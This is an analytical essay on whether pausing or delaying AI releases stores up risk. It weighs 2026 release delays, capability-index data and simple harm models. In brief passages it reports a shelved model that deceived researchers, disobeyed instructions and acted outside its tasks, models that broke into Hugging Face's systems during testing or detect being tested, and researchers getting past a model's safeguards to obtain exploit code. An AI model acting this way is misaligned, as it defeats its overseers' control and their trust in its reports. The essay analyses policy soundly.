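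The argument assumes that AI could be capable of a takeover and that one model could pass its goals to the next. People who doubt both may still accept Lifland's other reasons for releasing models publicly. If only a company's staff can use the best models, a few people hold a lot of power, the public is slower to notice how fast AI is advancing, and outside researchers have to study weaker models. Lifland thinks limited programs such as Project Glasswing lack most of the benefits of a public release.

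Lifland is therefore wary of laws that apply mainly when a company releases a model. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model to the public. A company could respond by releasing the model later and using it privately in the meantime. Legal liability for serious harm might have the same effect, because a model that only employees use rarely harms outsiders directly. Lifland thinks such policies may do more harm than good but is "far from confident".

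### The case for waiting

Lifland considers misuse the main counterargument. He thinks Mythos-class models pose little risk of global catastrophe, but expects that delaying the first models that pose a serious risk would reduce the danger for some weeks or months. He is less sure of the effect over the next one to five years, because delay also leaves defenders with less practice. In the long run, he expects delay to be harmful. If the worst weapons are invented by a future superintelligence, general preparedness will matter more than any particular defense.

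The balance could differ between kinds of attack. Biological weapons are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks. But a company can train a model to refuse dangerous questions about biology without hindering many defenders. Refusing questions about hacking would hinder more of them, because security workers need much the same skills as hackers.

Lifland also considers keeping public models permanently behind, so that defenders always have better tools than attackers. This would not necessarily cause a jump, because if every model came out three months late, the public would still see the same steps. But the amount held back would grow if progress sped up. Three months of progress is about 3.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the long-run trend, and about 7 points at the average pace between June and November 2026. Lifland adds that the policy would take discipline and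 cost companies a lot of money, and that the public would be badly prepared if a jump came anyway.

His other major concern is that rivals can use a public model for their own AI research, or train their models on its outputs. Anthropic has tried to prevent this. *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic at first secretly weakened Claude Fable 5's answers to people who seemed to be researching language models. After an outcry, Anthropic began telling users when it did this. The newsletter accuses Anthropic of using safety as an excuse to hinder competitors.

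Whatever the motive, this restriction widens the gap between internal and public access to AI research ability, the skill that worries Lifland most. The public can use Fable 5 for other work, but only Anthropic gets its full help with this. The restriction makes release safer in one way, but it partly defeats one purpose of release, which is to narrow that gap.

Lifland accepts that delaying a release could be worthwhile if it delays development or internal use. One way to judge the 2026 delays is therefore by whether they had either effect.

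### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and its less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were inside or outside the country. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

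The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, every model it tried could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If that is right, the withdrawal kept hardly any new hacking ability from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it had reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, who could check it.

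Anthropic had set Fable 5's safeguards to block many harmless requests, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still reach nothing dangerous. Anthropic says the Amazon technique got only into this safety margin. During the withdrawal, it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

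Some American organizations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and to provide staff and computing power to help with testing.

This is the only 2026 case in which the government's restriction clearly applied inside the company. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lifland thinks the order may have delayed internal use of the model but did not delay development. Anthropic's releases of Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July fit this view.

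The withdrawal could not have caused a jump by itself, because the public got back the model it had already used for three days. People also lost little general capability in the meantime, since the best model still on sale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.7 on the index, compared with 162.5 for Fable 5.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still off the market, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. The US government had never asked an American company to limit a model before its launch. OpenAI began the limited release the next day with around 20 organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

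The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source who said the administration had approved the release. A White House official replied that companies needed no such approval and that the testing was voluntary.

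An executive order of 2 June had directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its own restrictions as voluntary too. But the same government had just forced a competitor's best models off the market, so OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that even short delays are costly because companies recover much of the cost of training a model in its first few months on sale, before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison 2026). He also doubts that anyone would build $100 billion data centers to serve only the customers a government allows. If he is right, a long release pause would leave companies with less money for chips and training, so unreleased capability would build up more slowly. A two-week delay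 is probably too short to have much of this effect.

The government's request was about customers, so it gave OpenAI no reason to stop using GPT-5.6 internally or developing its successor. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months later.

### Did a jump follow?

Epoch AI's scores from 1 September show no unusual jump after either delay. The trend in this table is a line that Epoch AI fitted to record-setting models, extended beyond 9 June.

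| Model | Public release | Score | Trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 163.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 163.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both scored about two points below the trend. Sol scored 2.4 points higher than the standard version of GPT-5.5, released eleven weeks earlier, while the trend rises about 3 points in that time.

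These delays were too short to be much of a test, though. At the usual rate of progress, scores rise about 0.7 points in 19 days and 0.5 points in 13, but each score is uncertain by two or three points either way. Even the full 30 days in the executive order would hold back only a little over one point.

Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold Mythos Preview is a better test, because 15 weeks passed between that model's first internal use and the release of Fable 5. Anthropic's best public model before Fable 5 was Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 157.7 on 28 May. Twelve days later, Fable 5 scored 4.8 points higher. The two previous Opus updates had added only about one and two points. Fable is a separate line of models, so the step might have been larger even without a delay, but people who used only Anthropic's models did see a real jump.

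Fable 5 was only a small advance for the public as a whole, because OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 Pro in April and Fable 5 beat it by only 0.8 points. When one company holds back a model, its competitors keep releasing theirs, and the public gets used to similar abilities anyway. If a release pause covered every company, the public would not get used to them in this way.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved

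On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the reason was safety. The company had planned to launch the model in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). People expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. In internal tests it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

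OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra rather than postponing it, but much of what the company learned in making the model could still go into the next one. Canceling a release also does not stop a company's staff from using the model. By Lifland's reasoning, a model that deceives its developers is more dangerous as a researcher than as a product, because as a researcher it helps build its successor. The test results that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market were therefore an even better reason to keep it out of OpenAI's research.

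OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Hong places it at the top of the index with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. GPT-6 Astra had scored 169 on the same version of the index, so OpenAI's public models improved by about 5 points in roughly ten weeks, nearly twice the gain the trend predicts. This looks like the jump one would expect after a company skips a model.

But Anthropic's models seem to have improved even more over a similar period, and no canceled release explains that. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 2 points less than GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the index. If the difference is similar on the newer version, Fable 5.2 was about 7 points better than Fable 5.1. Faster progress at both companies is therefore the likelier explanation for OpenAI's jump. Fable 5.2 also came out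 before GPT-6.2 Astra, so the public already had access to an equally capable model.

The index may hide larger steps in particular fields. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from fields such as biology, law and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. A model this uneven might surprise or disappoint people depending on their occupation.

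### Harm before release

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing. Delaying public release does not protect against an accident like that, and longer testing could create more opportunities for one. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He expects a capable, misaligned model to do damage during training or internal tests.

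Hobbhahn's point supports Lifland's focus on what happens inside companies, but it does not imply that companies should release models faster. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks. Their access is often too limited for large tests, and some models can detect that they are being tested. Releasing every model before using it for research would put more pressure on pre-release testing unless that testing began earlier. Some testers want testing to start during training, which would also cover models that a company never plans to sell.

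### Delays in Europe

Europeans have sometimes waited for models that Americans could already use. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organization GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

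The report counts 68 delayed or missing releases across the two markets and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially on training with personal data, and it affected images, audio and video more than text. Other causes included shortages of computing power and poor support for local languages. Lifland lists the EU's AI Act among laws that could delay public release, but GovAI found no strong evidence that it had done so. This finding is preliminary because the data end before August 2026, when the relevant rules were due to become enforceable.

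Few of these delays kept anyone from the most capable models. The UK never had to wait for the model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The EU waited once, in 2024, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, although European developers could build on the model from the start. Opus was then only 0.3 points ahead of GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo overtook it within six weeks by Epoch AI's scores, so Europeans can hardly have faced a jump in capability when the web version arrived.

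A regional delay also differs from a worldwide one because people in the region can learn from what happens elsewhere. By the time a model reaches them, its maker may have fixed some of its faults. But an attacker in America can use the model against a European company whose own staff cannot get it and so have had no practice with it.

In a report, GovAI found no case from the first five months of 2026 in which a company released a model to the American public but delayed or withheld it in the EU or UK. In June, Europeans lost access to Fable 5 because of an American order. GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than European regulation.

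### Released but unused

People may not use everything a publicly released model can do. OpenAI calls this gap between capability and use "capability overhang". If a company released everything it has tomorrow, the gap between its internal and public models would close, but the capability overhang would remain and would probably grow at first.

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) tries to measure the gap by counting the reasoning tokens, or small pieces of text, that models produce for different users. Among subscribers to ChatGPT's $20-a-month plan, the user at the 95th percentile got seven times as much reasoning as the median user. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as much as the typical subscriber. Among active users of ChatGPT's enterprise version, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used a reasoning model.

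Reasoning tokens measure how much computation a model does, not how much value the user gets. Someone who wants help with a letter doesn't need long calculations. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time, but those people may have had jobs that suit AI. Comparisons between countries are even harder to interpret. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had some of the highest average use of reasoning, perhaps because $20 a month is a lot of money there and only keen users pay it.

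OpenAI has a commercial reason to describe low use as a problem, because it sells the proposed solution. The paper advertises OpenAI for Countries, a program that offers governments training, school software and data centers and had partnerships with 11 countries. The figures may still be right, but a report from a company with nothing to sell might have put more weight on people who tried the tools and found them unhelpful.

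The size of the gap also depends on what the models can really do. OpenAI cites its own test, GDPval, in which the best models of the time completed about 70% of professional tasks as well as experts. But when Hong tested much newer models on Epoch AI's own work, they all fell short of the standard expected of an employee. Some of the apparently unused capability may not exist outside the tests.

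OpenAI concedes that people need the ability and incentive to use AI in their work, as well as access to it, and that the gap may grow without deliberate effort. If new models keep arriving faster than people learn to use the old ones, society would fall further behind even if the releases were gradual. A release pause would give people time to catch up with the models already on sale, but the gap between the company's internal and public models would widen meanwhile. A training pause would give them the same time without adding stronger models to those the company has not released.

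## Where AI behaves like fuel and where it does not

A dry conifer forest meets all five conditions under which delay stores up danger, but none of the AI pauses clearly does. Which conditions a pause may not meet depends on what it stops. The table's last column covers unrepaired software flaws, which Anthropic tried to reduce by giving defenders Claude Mythos Preview first.

| Condition | Dry conifer forest | Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | AI training pause | AI release pause | Software flaws |
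|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The stock grows | Yes | Yes, as untested designs | Only if spending continues | Yes, as finished models | Not because of the pause |
| 2. The stock persists | For decades | Designs did, American test staff did not | Chips and methods mostly do | For months | For years |
| 3. The restraint ends suddenly | Yes, in extreme weather | Yes | Depends on the exit rule | Often, but rivals soften the jump | When attackers get a strong model |
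| 4. One big release does more harm | Yes | Unclear | Plausible, unmeasured | Plausible, unmeasured | Probably, since maintainers are overloaded |
| 5. Small early releases help | Yes, for about ten years | No sign of it | Mixed: more to study, but more progress | Depends on who gets the model | Yes, if defenders go first |

Brush builds up on its own, but AI capabilities advance only if someone buys chips and pays researchers. A training pause would therefore store up a lot of risk if companies kept spending as usual, and very little if investors lost interest. Restraint may also store up no risk if other people keep doing what it was meant to prevent. California's chaparral did not generally grow older under fire suppression, because people kept starting new fires. Similarly, when one AI company withheld a model, the public missed little because competitors kept releasing theirs.

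A shelved model soon goes out of date, unlike a thicket, which stays flammable for decades. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A model that one company held back for a year would probably be unremarkable when released. Chips and training methods keep their value for longer.

A government can lift a cap on AI in steps, but nobody can make a wildfire arrive in stages. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that AI capability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, partly because large jumps are rare in technology generally. This is reassuring about ordinary progress but not about the end of a pause. A company might then increase its computing power for training several times over at once, and capability could jump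 from one month to the next even if it rose smoothly with its inputs.

The fourth condition has the least evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives several reasons to fear very fast progress. Laws, regulators and infrastructure may fall behind, developers have less time to build safeguards, and a small technical lead can turn into a large gap in power. These are good reasons to think that a bigger jump is worse, but they don't establish that a jump twice as big is more than twice as bad, which the fire comparison needs.

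The fifth condition is where AI differs most from a forest.

### Releasing a model does not use it up

Releasing a model does not use it up the way a fire uses up its fuel. The company also gains revenue, user data and recruits for building the next model, and rivals can copy what they see. AI Impacts mentions that a frightening model may instead turn the public or the government against building more. Apart from that effect, if the fuel is capability itself, early releases add fuel.

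The comparison works better if the fuel is whatever a capable model could harm, such as unpatched software or people who have never seen a convincing fake. An early release can reduce this fuel by prompting people to patch the software or become more careful, though whether it does may depend on who gets the model first.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between an attacker and a defender over software flaws. Each week, the defender can try to find a flaw, write a patch, test it or ship it. Once a patch ships, users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the released patch, and write an exploit. A stronger AI model makes each of these technical steps more likely to succeed, but it does not make users install patches faster.

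When attackers and defenders moved from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview at the same time, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and defenders were hardly better off. Giving Mythos Preview to defenders first reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27, roughly the same as when both sides had GPT-4o. The best head start was 24 weeks, and bigger jumps in capability justified longer head starts. Withholding the model from both sides gave defenders no head start.

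These numbers are uncertain. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts to estimate how much each AI model helps, and they chose the penalty for delay themselves. They also assume that the attacker stays a generation behind until the company releases its model, but OpenAI was selling a comparable model about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The reasoning doesn't depend on the exact numbers, though. If defenders must complete more steps than attackers, a small release to everybody may not help them, and the simple picture of small fires using up the danger is wrong for hacking.

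### What people can do during a pause

Brush in a dry forest keeps accumulating if left alone. During an AI pause, people can do safety research and make repairs, which reduces the danger much as thinning a forest removes fuel without a fire.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates how productive the research would have to be. The AI Futures Project guesses that full-speed development carries a 75% chance of humans irreversibly losing control of AI, and that strict outside limits on risk could cut this to about 40%. Gan treats the limits as a 12-month pause. For both guesses to be right, ordinary safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger every month, which would halve the danger in about eight months.

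That rate is what the guesses imply, and nobody has measured the real one. Gan also notes that surveys of AI researchers give much lower risk estimates, with medians of 5 to 10%.

Waiting adds little danger in this scenario if the pause comes early, because the models already in use are not yet very dangerous. At full speed, about three-quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 of 18 months. The benefit of a pause depends heavily on what the company does with its chips during it. Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows at about twice the usual speed if the company moves its capabilities research chips to safety, and at half the usual speed if it uses every chip to serve customers. The same twelve months could therefore add four times as much safety knowledge under the first policy as under the second.

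In Gan's model, whether extra computing power becomes a hardware overhang also depends on how the company uses it. Computing power quadruples each year, so after a year's pause the company could follow its original research schedule, twelve months late, with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If it used the same chips to catch up, they would be an overhang. Brush is different because it can't help put out a fire.

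In the most cautious version, the company uses all its chips for safety research for a year, then all its spare chips after that. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the guesses imply. But customers get nothing for 30 months, and the company gives up 13% of the value of five years of service. Few companies would do this without a law that also bound their competitors. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the guesses imply, no policy in the model can keep each company's risk below about 1.6% a month without delaying AI by more than a year.

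A pause makes AI safer only if somebody uses the time well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to spend the extra time on serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing. Half-finished work may not help much. Finding software flaws does little if maintainers have no time to patch them, just as thinning a forest does little if crews leave the cut branches on the ground.

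### What a company can take back

A burn crew chooses its weather and clears a line around the site, but it cannot switch the fire off once it is burning. A company that runs a model on its own computers has more control after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the company's options: monitor how people use the model, limit or cut off their access, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model. Anthropic, for example, cut off every user of Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it.

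Publishing the weights gives up that control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall every copy and that the developer cannot make users install a fix. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. Theft would have much the same effect as publication. Even withdrawing a hosted model undoes only part of its release, because attackers keep the flaws they have found and rivals keep whatever their own models learned from its outputs.

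*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies the choice between learning by doing and learning by waiting. People learn about a technology by using it more widely, but in the paper's model they can't reverse that wider use. They can also learn by waiting, but this delays the benefits. A regulator who doesn't know how much a company knows, or how far the company's interests differ from society's, gets the best worst-case outcome with an adaptive speed limit. This limit caps how fast the technology can grow, and the regulator revises it as evidence comes in.

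The case for such a limit is strongest where a release is irreversible, as with published weights. A company that hosts its model can learn from releasing it at less risk, because it can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. But unlike a burn crew, which can measure humidity before lighting a fire, the company has no comparable way to measure whether people are ready for a model.

### Lightning, rivals and theft

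Lightning will eventually strike a forest, whatever foresters do. If rivals and thieves made it equally certain that a pause in AI deployment would end, the pause could only delay the AI's release.

For a release pause by one company, this is nearly true. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6–7 months in October 2026, so the gap may have stopped shrinking. Either way, a company that withholds a model for a year should expect others to release something similar first.

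Lightning ignites the brush that has accumulated, but a rival that catches up releases its own model and leaves whatever the first company has held back where it was. The public faces a sudden jump in capability only if the company that paused, or its government, panics and releases everything at once. Rivals therefore make it likely that a pause by one company will stop achieving much, which doesn't mean the pause is likely to end in disaster.

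A pause by all the leading companies would last longer than a pause by only some of them, because those behind would have less to copy. A worldwide agreement would leave no rivals outside it, though a member could still cheat or withdraw. The nuclear test moratorium lasted almost three years and ended when one side was ready to resume testing. It could instead have ended in the treaty that negotiators were seeking. Its collapse was therefore a political outcome, which nobody could have forecast the way they forecast weather.

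During a training pause, thieves can steal only models that have already been trained. If a company pauses release but keeps training, they can steal increasingly capable ones. A company can also use either kind of pause to improve its security and make theft less likely, whereas foresters cannot make lightning less frequent.

### Rules that restrain only careful developers

Kreider and colleagues call firefighting "regressive" when it puts out mild fires more readily than intense ones, borrowing the word from taxes that take a larger share from people with lower incomes. AI rules would be regressive in this sense if they held back careful developers but not careless ones.

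There is some sign of this in the United States, where the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for hacking ability but reportedly does not yet cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Open developers are not necessarily careless, and their models can help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. But safeguards on an open model are easier to remove, so rules that cover only closed models leave out some of the releases that are hardest to control.

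Suppose careful developers make eight releases a year, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident, and careless ones make two, each with a 5% chance. The expected number of accidents is 0.18 a year. A rule that stops only the careful developers reduces this to 0.10, although the average release is now nearly three times as likely to cause a serious accident. This resembles the simulated forests, where the heaviest suppression led to less fire overall but more severe fires. But if customers switch to the careless developers, who then make two extra releases to serve them, the expected number of accidents rises to 0.20, which is higher than it was without the rule.

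Fuel takes years to accumulate, while suppression bias appears as soon as crews start putting out mild fires. A month-long pause that only careful companies observed could therefore do harm even though almost nothing had time to build up.

For AI, progressive suppression would mean letting modest releases through quickly and concentrating on the most dangerous ones, whoever makes them. It would have a similar limit, because a national law may not reach a developer abroad, just as fire crews cannot stop the most intense fires.

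### One jump or four steps: an illustration

A simple illustrative model can help show which of these differences matter most. Its numbers are easy to work with rather than realistic.

Suppose a company can release a year of AI progress to the public in four equal steps, after 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, or in one jump after 12 months. The single jump causes 100 units of ordinary harm, such as fraud and break-ins. If harm is proportional to the size of a jump, each step causes 25 units, so dividing the jump does not reduce the total harm.

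Suppose that harm grows as the square of the jump's size. This could happen if a jump twice as big caused twice as many attacks and each attack did twice the damage because defenders were stretched. Each of four equal steps would then do a sixteenth of the harm of the single jump, or 6.25 units, and the four together would do 25. More generally, if harm grows as size to the power *p*, then *n* equal steps do *n*^(1−*p*) times the harm of one jump. With *p* at 1.5, four steps would do half the harm.

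This leaves out two things that favor waiting. First, each release may carry some chance of disaster however small the step, just as any prescribed burn may escape. Suppose a disaster does 1,000 units of harm and each release has a 1% chance of causing one, which adds 10 units of expected harm per release. Second, defenses may improve with time. Suppose this improvement reduces both kinds of harm at the same rate, whether or not anyone has used the new models.

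The table gives the expected harm for four steps, followed by the harm for one jump, when harm grows as the square of size.

| Chance of disaster per release | Defences never improve | Defences halve harm every 8 months | Defences halve harm every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 / 100 | 14 / 35 | 8 / 13 |
| 1% | 65 / 110 | 35 / 39 | 21 / 14 |
| 2.5% | 125 / 125 | 68 / 44 | 40 / 16 |
| 5% | 225 / 150 | 122 / 53 | 72 / 19 |

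If defences never improve, waiting is better only when the chance of disaster is above 2.5% per release. That threshold falls to 1.2% if defences halve the harm every eight months, about the rate implied by the guesses Gan used, and to 0.4% if they halve it every four months. With no chance of disaster, waiting is better only if defences halve the harm in less than about three months.

Real defences may improve more slowly than any of this. At the rate maintainers were patching the flaws Anthropic had reported, they would have needed nearly two years to clear half the backlog. Patching is only one kind of defence, but it belongs nearer the first column than the last.

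The case for waiting depends heavily on the assumption that each release carries a fixed chance of disaster, which may be wrong. Amodei rejects the idea of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because developers' choices affect the risk. A trial with fifty trusted organizations on a hosted model is surely less likely to end in disaster than publishing the weights. The danger might also depend on how large an advance each release makes, as part of it does in Gan's model. Suppose the 5% chance applied to the whole year's progress and was split equally among four steps. If defences halved harm every eight months, the expected harm would then be 41 units for four steps and 53 for one jump, whereas the table shows the steps doing much worse than the jump.

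Early releases may also teach people something that time alone does not. If each release has a 2.5% chance of disaster and defences halve harm every eight months, each release would have to reduce the danger of all later ones by a further 37% or so for releasing in steps to be better than waiting. That is a lot to expect from a public release if Landolt and colleagues are right that attackers gain as well.

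The model also assumes that the company fully catches up by the end of the year. If the company recovered only half the lost progress, the jump would be half as big and cause 25 units of ordinary harm instead of 100, not counting any improvement in defences. The rest of the progress would still come, but later, when defences might be better.
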